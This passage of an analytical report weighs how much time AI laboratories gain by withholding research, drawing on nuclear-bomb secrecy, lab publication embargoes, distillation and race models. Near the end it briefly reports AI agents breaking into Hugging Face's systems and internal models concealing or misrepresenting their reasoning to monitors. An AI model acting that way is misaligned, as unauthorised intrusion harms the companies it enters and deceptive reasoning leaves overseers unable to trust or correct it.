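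The formula can also greatly underestimate the delay. Suppose a project lacks one of the ten results it needs, and this reduces its output by 10%. The formula gives a delay of less than three months. But if nothing works without that result, the delay lasts until the project obtains it, which could take years. The Soviets might have been in this position if they had found out only from their own reactors that plutonium was unsuitable for a gun-type bomb. An average across thousands of scientists is a poor guide to cases like that, because most papers are not indispensable to anyone.

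Papers are a particularly poor measure of a secret programme. A count of journal articles would show almost no output from a physicist who spent 1943 to 1945 at Los Alamos, or from Soviet physicists who worked on their own bomb. To measure delay directly, a study would need the dates on which many directed programmes reached the same milestone, some with access to a result and some without. For the atomic bomb, there were only five such programmes by 1964, and they differed in almost everything besides access to results.

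## Whether AI laboratories can gain time by not publishing

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish less about them than they did a few years ago. Some hope to slow their competitors, and some say that openness would be dangerous. In either case, as with the historical restrictions, the question is how long withholding a paper delays a rival.

### What the laboratories hold back

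AI companies used to publish freely. Big technology firms recruited academics from universities partly by promising that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, which learn to write from huge amounts of text. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer.

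Google was unprepared for OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, Google told its researchers early in 2023 to hold papers back until the company had used the findings in its products. It worried that its papers had helped to create ChatGPT. Around the same time, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said his company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because sufficiently powerful AI would be too potent to give away.

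Albergotti reports that by early 2024, leading firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and telling some to stop publishing. A Stanford policy specialist told him that the companies still published many papers, but these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

The most detailed account of a publication policy is an April 2025 Financial Times report on Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists and reported that the laboratory had made its vetting of papers stricter, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind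 is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that the wait applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that one current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

According to the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that researchers learned early in the new process what they could publish. All these accounts go back to one newspaper report, so they don't confirm each other.

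| Restriction | Reason given or reported | Main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Google holds papers until it has used them in products (2023) | Its papers had helped competitors | Commercial |
| OpenAI stops sharing research widely (by 2023) | Very powerful AI would be dangerous to give away | Safety, by its own account |
| DeepMind delays some papers by six months (2025) | To keep a competitive edge | Commercial |
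| Anthropic limits access to its Mythos model (April 2026) | The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws | Safety, possibly with others |
| Anthropic and OpenAI seek control over outside evaluators' reports (October 2026) | To protect trade secrets | Commercial |

The motives for withholding a model are hard to separate. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, which relays a Bloomberg article, says that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its products and that Mythos was expensive to run. Keeping the model from the public also made it harder for Chinese companies to copy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expected laboratories to keep their best models private for a mix of all these reasons.

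Mythos is also a different case, because Anthropic restricted use of the model but publicly described what it could do. The DeepMind embargo is closer to what this report calls withholding, because it applies to papers that would otherwise have been published.

A company's motive for withholding research affects how it uses any time it gains. Google wanted to get its findings into products before anyone else could read them, and a lead used that way doesn't leave time for extra safety work. The motive also affects which results stay secret. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's own models doing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding the poor results for Google's models protects the company's reputation but would hardly slow a competitor.

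### What writers on AI have taken from the bomb

In a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace asked whether Szilard had really foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk, and what this might mean for advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary, he made several good predictions years in advance and probably slowed Germany, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to do the same with AI. The summary also says that the secrecy effort largely ended when Joliot refused to take part, but American physicists withheld their most important results a year later, so a failed first attempt at restraint doesn't rule out a second. Grace herself raises the harder objection that Germany fell behind for other reasons.

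Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) makes the main argument for secrecy as a way to gain time. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their data and computing power, so more of them stay close to the front. In a close race, a developer that spends, say, six extra months making an otherwise finished, very advanced system safe may lose its lead to a less careful one. It may also lose its lead if the safe version runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

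Bostrom thinks that openness about ordinary AI research does more good than harm in the short and medium term, and that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is probably good in the long term too. He also expects a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress. The weak point in the case for secrecy is its assumption that the leading laboratory is cautious, since a six-month lead adds no safety if the laboratory would never pause for that long.

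Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people trying to stop them. They first consider whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession") and whether the attacker could apply it. Publication helps an attacker most in a "Goldilocks zone", where the attacker is capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. In this report's terms, K is long and s is short in that zone.

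"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge: Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?" (2020) notes that AI researchers had borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps because a company can send everyone a fix within weeks. Knowing how to enrich uranium, by contrast, does not help anyone protect against nuclear weapons. The paper places AI somewhere in between, because many of its misuses exploit ordinary social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. It tentatively concludes that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

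This argument applies less well to a competing laboratory, which would probably make the discovery itself before long. Shevlane and Dafoe also tell researchers to ignore the chance that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is a reasonable way to design a rule for a field, but it doesn't show what one laboratory can achieve by staying silent, as Szilard found when Joliot refused to withhold his results.

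*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021) argues that the value of secrets depends on where progress comes from. According to the scaling hypothesis, existing methods will produce transformative AI if developers make the models large enough. If so, there may be no single idea in AI worth stealing in the way the implosion design was, and withholding ideas would matter little. The main objection, which the essay also raises, is that even firm believers in scaling warn that copying a large model takes a lot of "tweaking and special sauce". Much of what companies have stopped publishing is this kind of detail.

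Ord is the most pessimistic about keeping secrets. He guesses that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years, so a leader that put off safety work until the end would have almost no time left to do it. He draws the range from the American and British bomb programmes. A summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow about two months after the British finished it, and Soviet spies reported on plutonium about two years after Seaborg's group had first shown that it would split. (Counting from Turner's prediction of plutonium in May 1940 would make that 34 months.)

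Ord raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it had unusual help from sympathisers abroad, but he still expects spying to work well. Another difficulty with his argument is that the Soviets had the ideas within about two years but tested their bomb four years after the Americans. Ord's range estimates K, and a rival is just behind at the end of K only if it can use the idea immediately.

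### How soon a rival would find out anyway

AI laboratories can probably gain only a short time by not publishing. Outsiders took between two and sixteen years to find public-key encryption and the other secret results in cryptography, but for much of that time only a few dozen people were looking. Many more people work on AI, and several companies can train models near the frontier.

The time gained by not publishing depends a good deal on how many laboratories are working on the same problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight laboratories are looking for the same improvement. Each would take 24 months on average to find it, with the same chance of success in every month until it does. On average, the first laboratory finds it after three months. If that laboratory publishes, the wait ends for everyone. If it doesn't, each of the others must wait for its own discovery or a leak.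 Withholding results therefore gains far more time when every laboratory does it, and a single laboratory that prefers to publish can undo most of the gain.

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is a small test case. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but withheld the trained weights of its larger versions, the learned numbers that make a model work, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version by that October to show that withholding part of the work was futile. The delay was therefore about eight months at most. However, the students knew a lot about how OpenAI had built the model, and two students could not afford to train one of today's largest models. The case is better evidence about withholding weights after explaining the method than about withholding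 the method itself.

Ideas also spread when staff and interns move between companies, which Bostrom lists as an important route. An AI researcher can change employers within the same city, whereas a cryptographer at GCHQ could not take a job with a competitor and describe his work there. Even an AI researcher who keeps every document confidential will remember which experiments failed.

Theft may also be easier from AI laboratories than from weapons programmes. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that private firms have nothing like the government's clearance system, and that people who steal from them risk a lighter punishment than spies in a weapons programme, which makes money a stronger motive. Some programmers also believe that software should be open, which could be another motive. Spies would find it harder to pass on tacit knowledge, such as a good researcher's sense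 of which problems are worth trying, but published papers don't convey that either.

Even without a paper, a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and using them to train another. The rival doesn't have to learn how the model's makers achieved that ability. Companies use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which normally compete, have been sharing information on how to stop Chinese developers from distilling theirs, according to iPress. Withholding a paper while selling access to the model therefore protects less than it seems to, and the company would have to restrict the model as well, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

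### Whether a rival could use the result at once

In the nuclear cases, slack absorbed most of the delay. For example, a country with no uranium could not use a measurement of graphite. But an AI laboratory that already has the chips, data and engineers could try a better training method within days of reading about it, so its slack, s, may be close to zero. If K is five months and s is one month, not publishing delays the rival laboratory by four months.

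Secrecy in AI could be more effective than nuclear secrecy in one respect, because a short K with no slack can cause more delay than a long K with years of slack. This applies only to rivals with enough computing power. A university group that can't afford the training run has a lot of slack, so hiding the method from it gains no time.

Even a large company can't always use a new method as soon as it learns of it, because training a big model takes months and an engineer can't always add the method halfway through. Suppose a rival starts a large run every six months, can use a new method only at the start of one, and without secrecy would read about the method at a random point in the cycle. If secrecy holds the method back for two months, there is a one in three chance that the rival misses a start and loses six months. Otherwise it loses nothing. The average delay is still two months, but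 the delay in any particular case is either zero or six months.

The delays from withholding a series of results don't accumulate. If a laboratory finds an improvement every month and each takes five months to reach its rival, the rival is five months behind on methods after one year and still five months behind after three. For the same reason, DeepMind's six-month embargo can't put a reader of its papers more than six months behind on the embargoed work, unless a paper comes out too late for a training run and its methods have to wait for the next one. The delay will often be shorter, because competitors will have found some of the results themselves.

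### What launches and scores give away

The Americans' silence on fission helped Soviet physicists guess that the US had a bomb project. An AI company's silence can't alert its rivals in the same way, since they already know that it is building AI. In the accounting used here, A is therefore about zero. But companies also announce what their models can do, and rivals learn from these announcements which results are possible.

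News of a rival's success can quickly change a company's plans. After ChatGPT's release, Google sped up its launch process for AI products. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals, and OpenAI declared a "code red", according to Fortune (2026). Neither company needed to know the other's methods to decide to hurry. A high score on a standard test, a little like Hiroshima for Stalin, shows that spending money on the problem can succeed. The score is weaker evidence than an explosion because a company can choose which tests to report, but customers can soon check the model for themselves.

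A company that publishes the score but withholds the method still reveals that a method exists. That probably shortens K, because researchers elsewhere learn that the problem has a solution and start looking for it. Companies are unlikely to hide their scores for long, since they need them to attract customers and investors.

A laboratory may also want rivals to know how far it has got. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He also called for common limits that laboratories would pass only once they understood how their models behaved, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). Competitors can hardly agree to limits on work they keep secret from each other. They may also have learned from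 the figures how much they could gain from further training.

### What secrecy costs the laboratory

A company that stops publishing loses some of the work outsiders would have done with its results. The studies of secret patents found large losses of this kind, though smaller ones among the government's own contractors. Google may have benefited as much as anyone from outside research on the transformer. If it had kept the design secret in 2017, both OpenAI and Google might have been slower, since Google itself took more than five years to see what a competitor could do with it.

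Secrecy also makes hiring harder. Bostrom observes that researchers like to work where they can publish, because it builds their reputations, and that this probably matters most to the most talented young researchers. The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up that would like access to DeepMind's papers, warned that DeepMind's restrictions would slow progress in AI generally, according to The Next Web. If they slowed every laboratory equally, no laboratory's lead would change.

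Secrecy also deprives a laboratory of outside scrutiny, which is probably the more serious drawback. Bothe's mistake about carbon survived partly because the German Army did not pass on Hanle's correction. Similarly, if a laboratory hides how it trained a model, outsiders who might notice a fault cannot examine its methods. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that the most advanced models were the least transparent and that their makers disclosed little about training, according to News' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

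Even evaluators invited by AI laboratories can't always publish freely. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, relaying a Reuters report from October 2026, says that Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve its new outside evaluators' reports, although the evaluators would choose their own methods and write their own conclusions. OpenAI said it usually removed confidential information, but the same fact about a model can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on an incident that year in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though the researchers said their main conclusions survived. More than 200 scientists signed a letter asking for fully independent evaluation.

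### The measured gaps

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. These figures measure the lead, or something close to it, but not how much of the lead comes from not publishing.

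The followers may have fewer chips, less money or less experience, in which case they would still be behind even if every American laboratory published everything. They also have ways of catching up that don't depend on papers, including distillation. The gap between released models may differ from the gap between each company's best models. According to Freedom Bunker, over two dozen people told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than anything they had shipped. That account is third-hand, and the followers may have unreleased models too.

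The gaps suggest a rough upper limit on the time gained by withholding. Withholding changes the lead by D − A − C, so if the present lead is four months, full publication would have left a lead of 4 − (D − A − C) months. This is below zero only if the follower would have overtaken the leader. Assuming it would not have, withholding has added at most four months. The true figure is probably much smaller, because computing power must account for part of the gap. For a well-equipped rival, a few weeks to a few months seems a reasonable guess.

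A company's competitive position is weak evidence of whether its publication policy works, as Google's experience shows. Its models led the field in late 2025, several months after its tighter rules became public. By August 2026 they were behind the leading American models on tests of intelligence and coding, and some open Chinese models had passed them, according to Fortune. The rules might have failed, or Google might have done even worse without them. Google also cannot read the research its competitors have stopped publishing.

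Researchers could estimate the effect of secrecy directly by comparing how long followers took to match advances when the methods were public and when they were secret. They would have to adjust for the computing power that each advance required. People also hide their most important work, a problem Gross met with secret patents. If that work is harder to copy anyway, a simple comparison would overstate the delay that secrecy caused. A cleaner test might be whether followers suddenly began using a method in the months after an embargoed paper came out.

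### Whether a few months are worth having

A lead of a few months can matter more when progress is fast. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a laboratory with a four-month lead has a model that can do tasks twice as long as its rival's model can. If the doubling time were a year, the same lead would mean tasks only about a quarter longer. Such a lead could give a careful laboratory time to test a dangerous model, or to warn the companies whose software the model can break into, before anyone else has a similar model.

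*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the Korean War as an example. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. The first Soviet test came only ten months before the war began. If spying brought the bomb forward by even a year, Stalin would otherwise have had to decide before he had one. He had other reasons for changing his mind, so a slower Soviet programme might not have prevented the war. But the example shows that a delay can come at an important moment even if it is too short to affect the final balance of power.

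The best case for restraint is therefore quite narrow. A few companies would agree to hold back specific methods that a well-equipped rival could use immediately and would not soon discover. They would keep publishing their safety research and use the time gained to make their models safer. Such an agreement would need fewer members than Szilard's if only a handful of companies can train the largest models. But it would need to include the Chinese developers who release their models openly, or cover only methods that those developers are unlikely to discover.

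Opponents can reply that speed also makes the drawbacks of withholding larger. If a four-month lead is valuable, so are the two months a laboratory might lose to a mistake that outsiders could have pointed out. A four-month lead would also be too short for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example, and withholding probably accounts for only part of that lead.

It is also uncertain whether a longer lead makes a race safer. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes two mathematical models of such races. In one, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger is greatest when hostile competitors know about each other's progress and the leader is only slightly ahead, so secrecy could help by hiding progress and widening the lead. In the other, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Dafoe, a competitor that is far behind may cut corners on safety because it has no other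 chance of winning. A reader commenting on the essay added that if secrecy worked, the leader might not know it was ahead and so would be unwise to slow down.

A laboratory that hides work from its rivals also tends to hide it from regulators and independent researchers. According to Freedom Bunker, sources told Axios that some of the most advanced internal models had concealed their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. If so, outsiders have a strong reason to examine those models. Secrecy is also hard to end. Wellerstein, quoted in the essay, warns other sciences that controls "don't go away fast" and may not stop a technology from spreading. A company could set an expiry date on each restriction, as DeepMind reportedly did with its six-month embargo. If rivals really are only four months behind, an embargo of that length would outlast most of the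 advantage it protects.
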